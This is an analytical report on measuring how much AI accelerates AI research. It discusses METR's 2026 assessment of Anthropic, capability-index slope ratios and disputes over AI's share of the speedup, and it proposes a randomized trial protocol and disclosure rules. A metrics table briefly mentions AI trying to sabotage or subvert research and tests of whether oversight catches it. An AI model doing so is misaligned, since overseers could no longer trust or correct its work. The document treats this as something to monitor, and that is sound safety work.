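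The most damaging measurement errors are therefore those that change over time. If AI-era code was always 1.83 times as long as necessary, the correction lowers the uplift estimates in Kwa's model by the same proportion for late 2025 and spring 2026, and the doubling time stays at about seven months. If the factor rose from 1.4 in late 2025 to 1.83 by spring, the doubling time becomes about nine months. A survey has the same problem if its wording changes between rounds, and so does a success rate that rises because researchers have learned which tasks to delegate. A crude measure that stays the same can therefore be more useful to a forecaster than better measures that can't be compared with each other.

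Comparing two models avoids some of these errors. The 1.8x speedup in METR's pilot directly measures a change in uplift. The two models came out about four months apart, so if the result held for all research work, uplift would be doubling every 4.7 months. That is close to the five months calculated above from overall progress, but this may be a coincidence, since the pilot covered only one task.

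## Is AI progress speeding up, and is AI the cause?

Another way to study the trend is to start with the models instead of the researchers. This means measuring how fast AI capabilities are improving, checking whether the pace has changed, and then trying to work out how much of the change AI caused.

### How a capability index works

No single benchmark can track several years of progress, because early models score close to zero on hard benchmarks and recent models score close to 100% on easy ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to compare students who took different tests. It gives every model an ability *θ* and every benchmark a difficulty *b*, and picks the values that best match the recorded scores. A common formula, which Epoch AI applies to individual questions in a similar index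 for mathematics, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>)

where *a* sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

If two benchmarks have difficulties of 130 and 150, both with *a* = 0.1, then a model that scores 27% on the easier one has an ability of 120, and a model that scores 73% on the harder one has an ability of 160. The models are 40 points apart on the index, even though they were never tested on the same benchmark. This works only if enough other models were tested on both benchmarks to show how much harder the second one is. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

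Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. According to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

To detect an acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time, one before a chosen date and one after. The *slope ratio* is the second slope divided by the first. The forum user dprkay (2026) uses a recent AECI slope of 29 points a year in *dprkay's Shortform*. If the earlier slope was 15 points a year, the ratio is 1.9.

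A slope ratio measures acceleration only if a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that METR's time horizon does not meet this condition. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, Fithian estimated how difficulty for AI rises with the time a person needs, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An index can have the same problem. If a model family gains 10 points one year and 20 the next, the slope ratio is 2, but if each of the first 10 points was worth 1.5 of the later ones, the true ratio is 1.33.

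### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It also reviewed Anthropic's own analyses of AI speedup and its forecasts for a future model, according to a passage from the assessment that Mowshowitz quotes. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyze the data.

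*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests from METR, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR relied on the scores Anthropic had recorded for them.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times.

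The main evidence that METR could publish is the AECI. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, it got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4.

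METR also guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Lifland and colleagues used that guess to get their factor of about 1.7 for AI alone. For now, AI speeds up progress mainly by helping people. METR reported that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though some researchers described "signs of life".

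### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and METR could say when Anthropic had done so and whether a conclusion depended on what was removed. By METR's account, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists the missing items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version, adds that the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration are also missing.

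Outsiders can therefore argue about the slope, but they have to take the 80% on trust. They also can't evaluate every rival explanation, because, as dprkay points out, one Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation for the acceleration appears in the assessment only as a redacted non-AI factor.

Publishing all the evidence would not have settled the matter either, because another team might have reached a different number from the same documents. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

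METR has some reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. It acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. One team member discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Halfway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. But METR does not seem to have been especially deferential, because it published a conclusion that was less convenient for Anthropic than the company's own public position. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he also conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check.

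### Did the slope really change?

A single large jump can look like a lasting change in pace. If an index usually rises by 15 points a year but gains an extra 6 at once when a company releases a much larger model, it rises by 21 points that year. A line from the start of that year to the end is then 1.4 times as steep as before, even though the underlying pace is still 15 points a year.

Anthropic's data contain a jump like this. In the spring, the company put Claude Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the earlier trend of about 13.6 points a year, a gain equal to about five months of progress. Claude Opus 4.7, a later but less capable model, was only 1.0 point above the trend.

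Telling a one-time jump from a faster pace requires data from more models, and including unreleased ones let METR check sooner. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change, but that the newer internal models rule this out. Adding the internal models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's earlier reports, to 1.9. To place released and unreleased models on the same timeline, METR dated each internal model by when most employees could use it.

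A jump and a faster pace can also occur together. dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph with both, which gave a slope ratio of 1.63. Another version, which assumed that Mythos would take ten weeks to affect the research, gave a ratio of 1.69.

| Analysis | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| Main estimate (METR) | 1.9 |
| Other assumptions about the index (METR) | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers (METR) | 1.4 |
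| Jump at Mythos plus a change in slope (dprkay) | 1.63 |
| The same with a ten-week delay (dprkay) | 1.69 |

Epoch AI's public index allows a rough check that doesn't depend on Anthropic's data. The score of Anthropic's best model rose from 126.5 in February 2024 to 146.9 in September 2025, then to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It rose by 12.9 points a year in the first period and 22.4 in the second, a ratio of 1.7. But the 90% interval for Fable 5's score runs from 159.3 to 165.8, and across that interval the ratio ranges from 1.4 to 2.1. The ratio also depends on the end date. Anthropic's next large model, Claude Opus 5, came out in late July and did not beat Fable 5 on the index, so extending the second period to that date lowers the ratio to 1.5.

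All of these estimates are above 1, so Anthropic's scores probably started rising faster. The public evidence that their rate of increase doubled is much weaker.

### Is Anthropic catching up?

Anthropic's slope may have changed because the company adopted a method that its competitors already used. Epoch AI finds that the best score from any developer has risen at a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and developers train them with large amounts of reinforcement learning. The best models without this ability had improved by 6 points a year.

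In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR published its assessment, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's acceleration, of about the same size, came in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up about twofold once, and the frontier did not speed up twice. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic's acceleration could have had the same cause as OpenAI's and come a year later.

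This would also help explain why the ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. METR itself suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other developers do.

An industry's total can mislead in the opposite way. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold. Growth in the total sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of it, which can happen even if neither company's growth rate changes.

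nostalgebraist's explanation fits the timing of the change well, and METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It does less to explain the present. If the new training method gave a lasting boost, the pace should have roughly doubled in late 2025 and then stayed there. dprkay instead suspects that the ratio was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2, which would fit a growing contribution from AI. The published scores are too noisy to tell these two paths apart.

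In April, Epoch AI tested how well eight curves, from a single straight line to a curve that becomes infinite at a fixed date, predicted later scores. It fitted each curve to the scores up to some date, predicted the next six months, and repeated this with later dates. For the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index, one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest predicted best. Several curves that keep getting steeper did almost as well, so the data did not establish how fast progress would be a year later.

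### What the scores cover

In AP's (2026) summary of METR's finding, Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. But METR's conclusion covered only well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. These tasks are also the easiest to train on. The one index on which Epoch AI found no acceleration uses machine learning problems where a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused their training on this setup. However, there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test might have missed a change.

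Benchmarks that have become too easy also make the index less reliable. In the formula above, raising a score from 98% to 99% takes about 18 times as large an increase in ability as raising it from 50% to 51%. When scores are near 100%, a few mislabelled questions can therefore shift a model's place on the index by several points. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated in this way, which affects recent models most and therefore the second slope more than the first.

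dprkay raises the possibility that the index produces straight lines by construction, because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models. If each new benchmark is just hard enough to challenge the best model, the scores may depend partly on how often new benchmarks appear. An index like this could hide a real acceleration as easily as it could create a false one.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

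METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster. An input that keeps doubling every year, as it did before, helps progress continue at its old rate, but only a change in the input's growth rate can explain a change in the rate of progress.

Hiring more researchers is plausibly part of the cause. Of the eleven Anthropic researchers METR quotes, two mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor, according to dprkay. Others described effects of AI. One told METR that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed.

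More experiments need more experiment compute, and Tadepalli points out that METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute. He argues that experiment compute probably did grow faster, because AI made it more valuable. In Greenblatt's formula, labor<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>, the value of one more GPU hour depends only on how much labor there is per GPU hour. If AI multiplies labor by *K* and the price of compute stays the same, it is worth buying more compute until compute has also grown by a factor of *K*. Algorithmic progress then speeds up by a factor of *K*<sup>0.55</sup> × *K*<sup>0.45</sup> = *K*. AI directly contributes only the *K*<sup>0.55</sup> factor, which is 55% of the speedup on a logarithmic scale.

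Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by a Claude model, applies the 55% to METR's 80%, which leaves 44% for AI, 36% for experiment compute and 20% unexplained. If progress is now twice as fast, AI alone would have made it 1.36 times as fast with compute held at its old trend, rather than the roughly 1.7 times implied by the 80%.

Tadepalli infers this growth in compute from Anthropic's incentives and did not observe it. The interviews offer some support, since one researcher told METR that coding was no longer a bottleneck but ideas and compute still were. Barlark also relays his answers to three objections:

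- *Extra compute gets more expensive.* A company has to take it from training or from paying customers. Tadepalli calculates that the price would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute for AI's share to reach 80%.
- *Anthropic could not move its compute quickly.* For AI to get 80%, the company would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this very unlikely, because he thinks AI companies pay close attention to dividing up their compute.
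- *Labor matters more than the formula assumes.* If labor's exponent were 0.9, AI would keep most of the credit. Tadepalli replies that AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates, which suggests a lower exponent.

The answer on prices is stronger than it looks. With a 2.5-fold price rise, the formula attributes 80% of the combined effect of AI and compute to AI. If a fifth of the acceleration has other causes, AI's share of the whole is still only about 64%. The claim that AI caused less than half is less secure, because AI's share is 0.8 times the labor exponent and exceeds one half if the exponent is above 0.625. Greenblatt considers an exponent of 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would make AI's share 56%.

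The two sides may also be using different counterfactuals. If AI gets credit for compute that Anthropic bought because of AI, 80% could be right. With compute held fixed, as in the definition of uplift, Tadepalli's lower figure is closer. He also argues that a large role for compute favors regulations that restrict research compute.

### Why a company is harder to take apart than a search method

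Researchers had a similar dispute over what deserved credit for the gains in neural architecture search, and they could settle it by *ablation*, which means removing one part of a system and running the rest again. Li and Talwalkar replaced the search method with random search in the same search space. Yang and colleagues kept the networks the same and varied the training recipe. Each test took days, and the results showed that most of the gains came from the search space and the training recipe.

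Nobody can observe how an AI company would have progressed without coding agents, and at Anthropic the agents improved while the company was also hiring, buying compute and changing how it trained its models. The agents' effects also take time to appear. dprkay guesses that an improvement in pretraining, the long first stage of training, takes three to six months to reach a finished model. A faster model released in October could therefore be due more to the agents used in April than to those used in October.

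Taking AI away from one team would measure only part of its effect, because teams share code and results, and that team would still benefit from improvements other teams made with AI. Taking it away from everyone for several months would be a much better test, but a company competing with others is unlikely to try it.

Even a perfect ablation would not produce a unique percentage for AI's share of the speedup. Suppose AI makes progress 1.5 times as fast and extra experiment compute makes it 1.33 times as fast, together doubling it. Removing AI would lower the rate from 2 to 1.33 times the original, eliminating two thirds of the gain, while removing the extra compute would lower it to 1.5, eliminating half. These shares add up to 117% because each factor increases the gain from the other. Any single figure, such as 80%, therefore depends on a rule for dividing the overlap, and Tadepalli's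 use of logarithms is only one such rule.

### Anthropic's threshold

These percentages matter because Anthropic's safety policy depends on them. Cotra explains that the version in force since July 2026 sets two conditions for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI R&D. It must also be plausible that automating AI R&D is the cause, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

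Anthropic had given less consideration to partial automation in its earlier arguments. In its May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the overall argument left out the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all of the research. METR added that, based on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low.

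In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Its private report, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, the central estimate there was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

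METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published together with the November assessment, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with the uncertainty in either number. A policy with a sharp cutoff gives the company a reason to care which side an estimate falls on, even when the data are too imprecise to determine which side is correct.

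In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it.

Cotra's reading is reasonable for the first condition, since METR's central estimate is a roughly twofold acceleration and the policy also counts acceleration that Anthropic only expects. However, the policy refers to overall capabilities, while METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. The policy also compares progress with the fastest sustained earlier rate, and METR says Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the acceleration look too large.

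Whether the second condition is met depends on how much of the acceleration is credited to AI, which is disputed. The policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause, and by METR's 80% figure it clearly is. By Tadepalli's figures, AI is still the largest single cause, but more than a third of the acceleration comes from the kind of input that the condition treats separately. Better measurements would not settle whether compute that a company bought because of AI should count for or against the threshold, because that depends on the policy's wording.

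## A design for measuring uplift credibly

If a company defines its threshold before it measures anything, it can't adjust the definition to suit the result. The protocol below therefore starts with that definition, then applies the remedies from earlier sections in a single study run jointly by a company and an outside evaluator. The company supplies the researchers, projects and compute. The evaluator keeps the plan, assigns projects at random and holds the test data, because these are the easiest ways to influence the result.

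### The protocol

1. State the quantity and the decision that depends on it. For example, the study might estimate how much faster pretraining researchers finish projects with the current agent than without AI, given the same GPU-hours. Writing this down stops anyone from measuring a task speedup and later reporting it as faster progress. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) has a useful template, in which a claim must fit into one sentence that names the people, the AI access, the effect with its interval, the comparison and the period. The decision also determines how precise the study must be. By Greenblatt's formula, AI doubles overall progress only at a researcher uplift of 5.3, so an interval from 1.3 to 2.5 would be narrow enough to rule that out.

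2. Register the analysis in advance, so that nobody can try several analyses and keep the most convenient one. The wide range of slope ratios that METR got for Anthropic shows how much room there is. The plan should list the outcomes, the reasons for excluding a project and any formula for converting speedups into progress. Toner and colleagues note that experts with different expectations about automation also make different assumptions about how AI research works, so the plan should state those too. A company that wants to keep the plan private can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, which reveals nothing but later proves that the file is unchanged.

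3. Sample projects from real research. The evaluator draws them at random from the company's list of planned work, in proportion to the hours researchers usually spend on each type. This avoids a collection of tasks that happen to suit agents. Every project drawn stays in the results, so participants can't withhold the ones they would hate to do by hand. Managers rate the value of each project before the draw, which keeps "Cadillac tasks" from inflating the average.

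4. Assign the projects to four arms, so that AI gets no credit for what people or a simple search would have achieved anyway. The arms are people with the current AI, people with an older model, people without AI where feasible, and automated search alone. The last arm uses the current agent with nobody steering it, and a classical optimizer for projects that are mostly tuning. A few projects should go to every arm, like METR's fixed task, to allow a comparison on identical work.

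5. Equalize compute and tuning, or put a price on the difference. Otherwise extra effort can look like a better method. Each arm gets the same GPU-hours per project and the same budget for tuning the old method, and the evaluator records tokens and human hours separately.

6. Lock a hidden test that neither people nor agents can reach, which keeps a search from learning the test or exploiting the scorer. Where no program can score the work, experts grade it without knowing which arm produced it.

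7. Re-run the winners from every arm with new seeds, and use only the new scores. This removes the luck that made them winners.

8. Test the surviving changes with at least ten times the compute, adjusting the settings of both the old and new versions for the larger scale. A change that helps only in short runs fails here.

9. Follow each project until the company adopts or drops the result, for up to a year. Without this step, the study would count work that nobody uses, such as code that passes its tests but that maintainers would reject, which METR found to be common.

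10. Publish the failures along with the successes, and keep an audit trail of prompts, logs, seeds and model versions. This prevents selective reporting and lets someone else check the account. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that the strength of a claim depend on how far others can verify it, from simple disclosure of what the researchers did to a repeat of the study with new participants.

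### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent reports that its new training program reaches a target loss in 100 GPU-hours, while the company's existing program needs 130. The evaluator then carries out steps 5, 7 and 8.

| Stage | Old program (GPU-hours) | Agent's program (GPU-hours) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's claim | 130 | 100 | 1.30 |
| Old program re-tuned | 112 | 100 | 1.12 |
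| Fresh runs of the agent's program | 112 | 103 | 1.09 |
| Larger model, about ten times the compute | 1,060 | 1,000 | 1.06 |

On a logarithmic scale, 57% of the claimed gain came from poor tuning of the old program, 11% was luck, and 10% disappeared at the larger scale. The remaining 22% is a real improvement.

The checks use a lot of compute. Suppose re-tuning takes 4,000 GPU-hours, the same as the agent's search. Ten fresh runs of each program add 2,150, and three runs of each at the larger scale add 6,180, for a total of 12,330. A speedup of 1.06 saves 5.7% of training compute, so the new program saves as much compute as the checks used once the company applies it to training that would otherwise have needed about 218,000 GPU-hours. That is a small amount of training compute for a leading AI company, though a large amount for a university.

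To measure how much faster the research went, the evaluator also has to count the human hours and compute used in every arm. Suppose this project was one of five assigned to every arm. People with AI and people without it each got a speedup of about 1.06 from one project and failed on the other four, and each group used 20,000 GPU-hours. The successful project took 60 hours of human work with AI and 180 without, a task speedup of 3. All five projects together took 300 hours with AI and 600 without, so the speedup is only 2 when the failures are included.

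The AI group also used $10,000 worth of tokens. If an hour of work costs $100, the AI group spent $40,000 and the other group spent $60,000, excluding GPUs, so AI reduced spending by a factor of only 1.5.

If such projects take up a quarter of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, a speedup of 2 gives a researcher uplift of 1.14. By Greenblatt's formula, algorithms would then improve 1.08 times as fast. If AI helped equally with the whole job, the uplift would be 2 and algorithms would improve 1.46 times as fast. This calculation does not use the agent's original figure of 1.30. If the group without AI had needed only 240 hours, the same training program would have been evidence that AI slowed the researchers down.

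The comparison also shows whether the people without AI found the better settings, which determines whether the tuning gain of 1.16 (130/112) counts as uplift.

### How many tasks a trial with people needs

Five independent projects per arm are far too few to establish a speedup of 2. Project hours vary widely, and a standard deviation of 0.8 on a natural logarithm scale is plausible for a mixed set, so a typical project differs from the average by a factor of about 2.2. With that much variation, the 95% interval around a speedup of 2 would run from about 0.7 to 5.4.

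The earlier sample-size formula gives the number needed if one uses the logarithm of the speedup, *s*, as the difference to detect:

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.8² / (ln *s*)²

For a speedup of 1.5, this comes to about 61 tasks per arm. Even then, the interval around an estimate of 1.5 would run from 1.1 to 2.0.

The formula assumes the tasks are independent, but tasks done by the same person are not. If each person does *m* tasks in a single arm, and a share *ρ* of the variation comes from differences between people, *n* has to be multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With five tasks per person and *ρ* = 0.2, the factor is 1.8.

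| True speedup | Independent tasks per arm | Tasks per arm, five per person | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 302 | 543 | 109 |
| 1.5 | 61 | 110 | 22 |
| 2 | 21 | 38 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 15 | 3 |

Giving each person tasks in several arms avoids most of this penalty, and it is safe here because the evaluator draws the tasks. *Principles and Guidelines* would also allow a false alarm rate of only 0.5%, instead of 5%, for new claims about cause and effect, which raises the number of tasks needed from 61 to about 104.

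Some researchers question whether uplift studies should aim for statistical power at all. After trying out a laboratory protocol on volunteers, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes that a rich description of how AI changes people's work is more useful than a yes-or-no test. Description explains results that a single number can't. Luca Righetti, who helped run a biology trial, writes in a post for METR (2026) that 40% of its participants never uploaded an image to the AI, although this might have helped them troubleshoot their experiments. But a company with a numerical threshold also needs an estimate. For small trials, the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) recommends stating what the study does and doesn't have the power to show.

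### The metrics this would supply

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI R&D and its effects. They consider the metrics most useful together, since each misses some things.

| Metric | Would the protocol supply it? |
|---|---|
| 1. AI performance on research tasks | Yes, from automated search alone |
| 2. Comparison of people, AI, and people with AI | Yes, this is its main result |
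| 3. Tests of whether oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research | No |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behavior | No |
| 5. Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance | Partly, for the changes in the study |
| 6. Staff views on AI use and productivity | Yes, if participants also estimate their own speedup |
| 7. AI's role in high-stakes decisions | No |
| 8. How researchers divide their time | Yes, because sampling projects requires it |
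| 9. Defects in AI-generated work, by level of human review | Partly, for the audited projects |
| 10. Incidents in which AI tried to subvert research | Partly, if the logs reveal any |
| 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance | No |
| 12. Division of compute among activities | Partly, within the study |
| 13. Compute's share of R&D spending | Partly, within the study |
| 14. Actions that AI may take with or without approval | No |

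Most of the missing metrics concern oversight, which matters to Chan and colleagues as much as speed does. A company could precisely measure an uplift of 3 without knowing whether its staff can still catch an agent's mistakes.

Metric 8 would be valuable even without a trial, because Kwa had to guess how Anthropic's researchers divided their time. Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen, though they expect privacy concerns. The software would also miss time spent thinking away from a computer.

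They also warn that automating the last task that still needs people might barely change the metrics but greatly accelerate progress. An average uplift could miss this acceleration too, so the study should report the speedup for each type of work and identify which types still depend on people.

### A one-page reporting sheet

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience running trials like these. One interviewee complained that company reports often leave out basic facts, such as whether participants had a day or a week for the task. A reporting sheet with fixed entries would make such gaps obvious. The example below uses invented entries to describe a full trial in which the training program from the worked example was the best single result.

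| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Pretraining researchers finished projects 1.5 times as fast with the current agent as without AI, January to March (95% interval 1.1 to 2.0) |
| Decision | Whether AI has doubled the pace of overall progress |
| Held fixed | GPU-hours per project, tuning budget, deadline |
| Plan | Registered December 10; one later change, explained in the full report |
| Projects | 260 listed, 183 drawn, 171 finished, 12 abandoned |
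| Arms with people | 61 projects each for the current agent, an older model and no AI |
| Versions | Exact model, agent software and instructions, frozen for the whole study |
| Resources per arm | Human hours, GPU-hours and token costs, including failed projects |
| Best single result | 1.30 claimed; 1.12 after re-tuning; 1.09 on fresh runs; 1.06 at ten times the compute |
| Adoption after six months | 31% adopted with AI, 29% without, the rest dropped or undecided |
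| Conversion | Researcher uplift and progress acceleration, with the formula and time shares behind them |
| Blind spots | Too small to detect a speedup below about 1.5 reliably; no hardware projects |
| Checks | Who held the test, who re-ran the analysis, and what the company removed from the report |

The last row matters most to outsiders because a company that removes evidence should at least have to name the conclusions that depended on it.

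### Cost, reluctance and models that change

A large AI company could afford this trial. Three arms of 61 projects, at 16 hours per project, would take 2,928 hours and cost about $440,000 at $150 an hour. A hundred researchers who each used as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher did in October would spend that amount on AI in about two days at list prices. Because the projects are real work, the company would have paid for most of the hours anyway. It would lose the output that people forgo by working more slowly without AI.

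Skilled organizers may be harder to find than funding. The biology trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and Righetti considers talent the main obstacle to running more such trials. An AI company would already have participants and computers, but it would still need staff to recruit teams, track compliance and read logs.

Four new frontier models came out during that trial, so any result will describe AI that is already out of date. A model can also change without notice during a study. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues found that a model had begun to refuse more requests, though its name had stayed the same. An AI company can prevent this by freezing its own model. To keep up with new releases, Righetti suggests a trial every six months, with quicker tests in between. Including the same older model in each trial would allow researchers to compare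 results across trials without multiplying a long chain of estimates, although people may work less well with that model as their habits change.

Many researchers won't want to work without AI, as METR found with software developers. If they are right about how much it helps, the arm without AI can be small, because detecting a threefold speedup takes only about eight independent tasks per arm. Companies can also release a new model first to a randomly chosen half of their teams and use the other half, which keeps the previous model, as a comparison group. Paskov and colleagues report that one practitioner considers such staggered releases an underused opportunity. A staggered release measures only the gain over the previous model, but a company could run one with every new model.

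Participants assigned to work without AI may also use it anyway. The practitioners suggest blocking it on participants' computers and letting people admit at the end, without penalty, that they broke the rules. Participants will always know whether they have AI, so enthusiasm may account for part of the effect.

The trial that Righetti helped run is a good argument for taking this trouble. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 5.2% of novices with a language model completed the laboratory workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Most experts had expected AI to help more, and the researchers could show this because they had collected forecasts in advance. Forecasts by AI company staff would be just as useful, given how badly the developers in METR's study misjudged their own speed.

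### Secrecy, incentives and outside audit

A company might want a high uplift estimate to impress investors and recruits, or a low one to avoid stricter safeguards. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention. Random assignment and a hidden test guard against both biases, but only if someone outside the company controls them. The evaluator also needs some protection, since a company could respond to criticism by denying it future access.

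*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal for federal law from the US advocacy group ARI, has several rules that would help. Developers would pay private auditors through a fund run by the regulator, no auditor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and auditors would rotate. Large developers would also file confidential reports on R&D automation every quarter and within four business days of any major change. The law would penalize knowingly false statements, but never a truthful disclosure alone. This removes one reason to lie, but a company would still prefer a low uplift figure if a high one triggers expensive safeguards.

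Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) want less compulsion. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, they recommend that companies voluntarily publish automation data, including how often people review delegated tasks and how much compute goes to experiments that AI designed. They would limit legal requirements for public disclosure to information about managing risks. They argue that secrecy is a manageable problem because most leading companies in the US and China probably already know the industry's general technical trends, and because the public interest in each company's automation outweighs the company's commercial concerns. They make an exception for new breakthroughs.

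Their argument about secrecy is convincing for an uplift figure, which reveals how fast a company works but not how it trains its models. It is less convincing for the evidence behind the figure, such as a list of planned projects. Different readers should therefore get different amounts of detail. The public could see the reporting sheet, a regulator could see the results for each type of work, and the evaluator could see everything. Charnock (2026) likewise envisions both public documents and private periodic reports in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*. The company and the evaluator should agree on what may be redacted before they know the results.

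Under voluntary publication, a company with an awkward result can keep quiet, and Fist and colleagues' argument doesn't solve this problem. ARI's mandatory filings would. They rely mainly on figures that an auditor can check in company records, such as the share of compute that goes to autonomous AI work, and treat companies' own estimates, such as how many researchers' hours the AI is worth, only as a supplement. This is a sensible precaution against inflated claims, but compute share, like agent hours, measures input rather than output. A registered trial with an audit trail would give the regulator a measure of output that an auditor could also check. Quarterly trials would be too frequent, so each quarterly filing could contain the company's records and every second one could also include a new trial.

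US law currently requires very little of this. Fist and colleagues found minimal public disclosure requirements for R&D automation in federal or state law, and a 2024 federal proposal for regular reporting on frontier AI development never took effect. One pending bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, comes close to requiring an uplift measurement. It would require a report on any internal model that has shown, without prompting, that it can materially accelerate advanced AI research. Companies could interpret "materially" very differently unless the rules also specify how to measure the acceleration.
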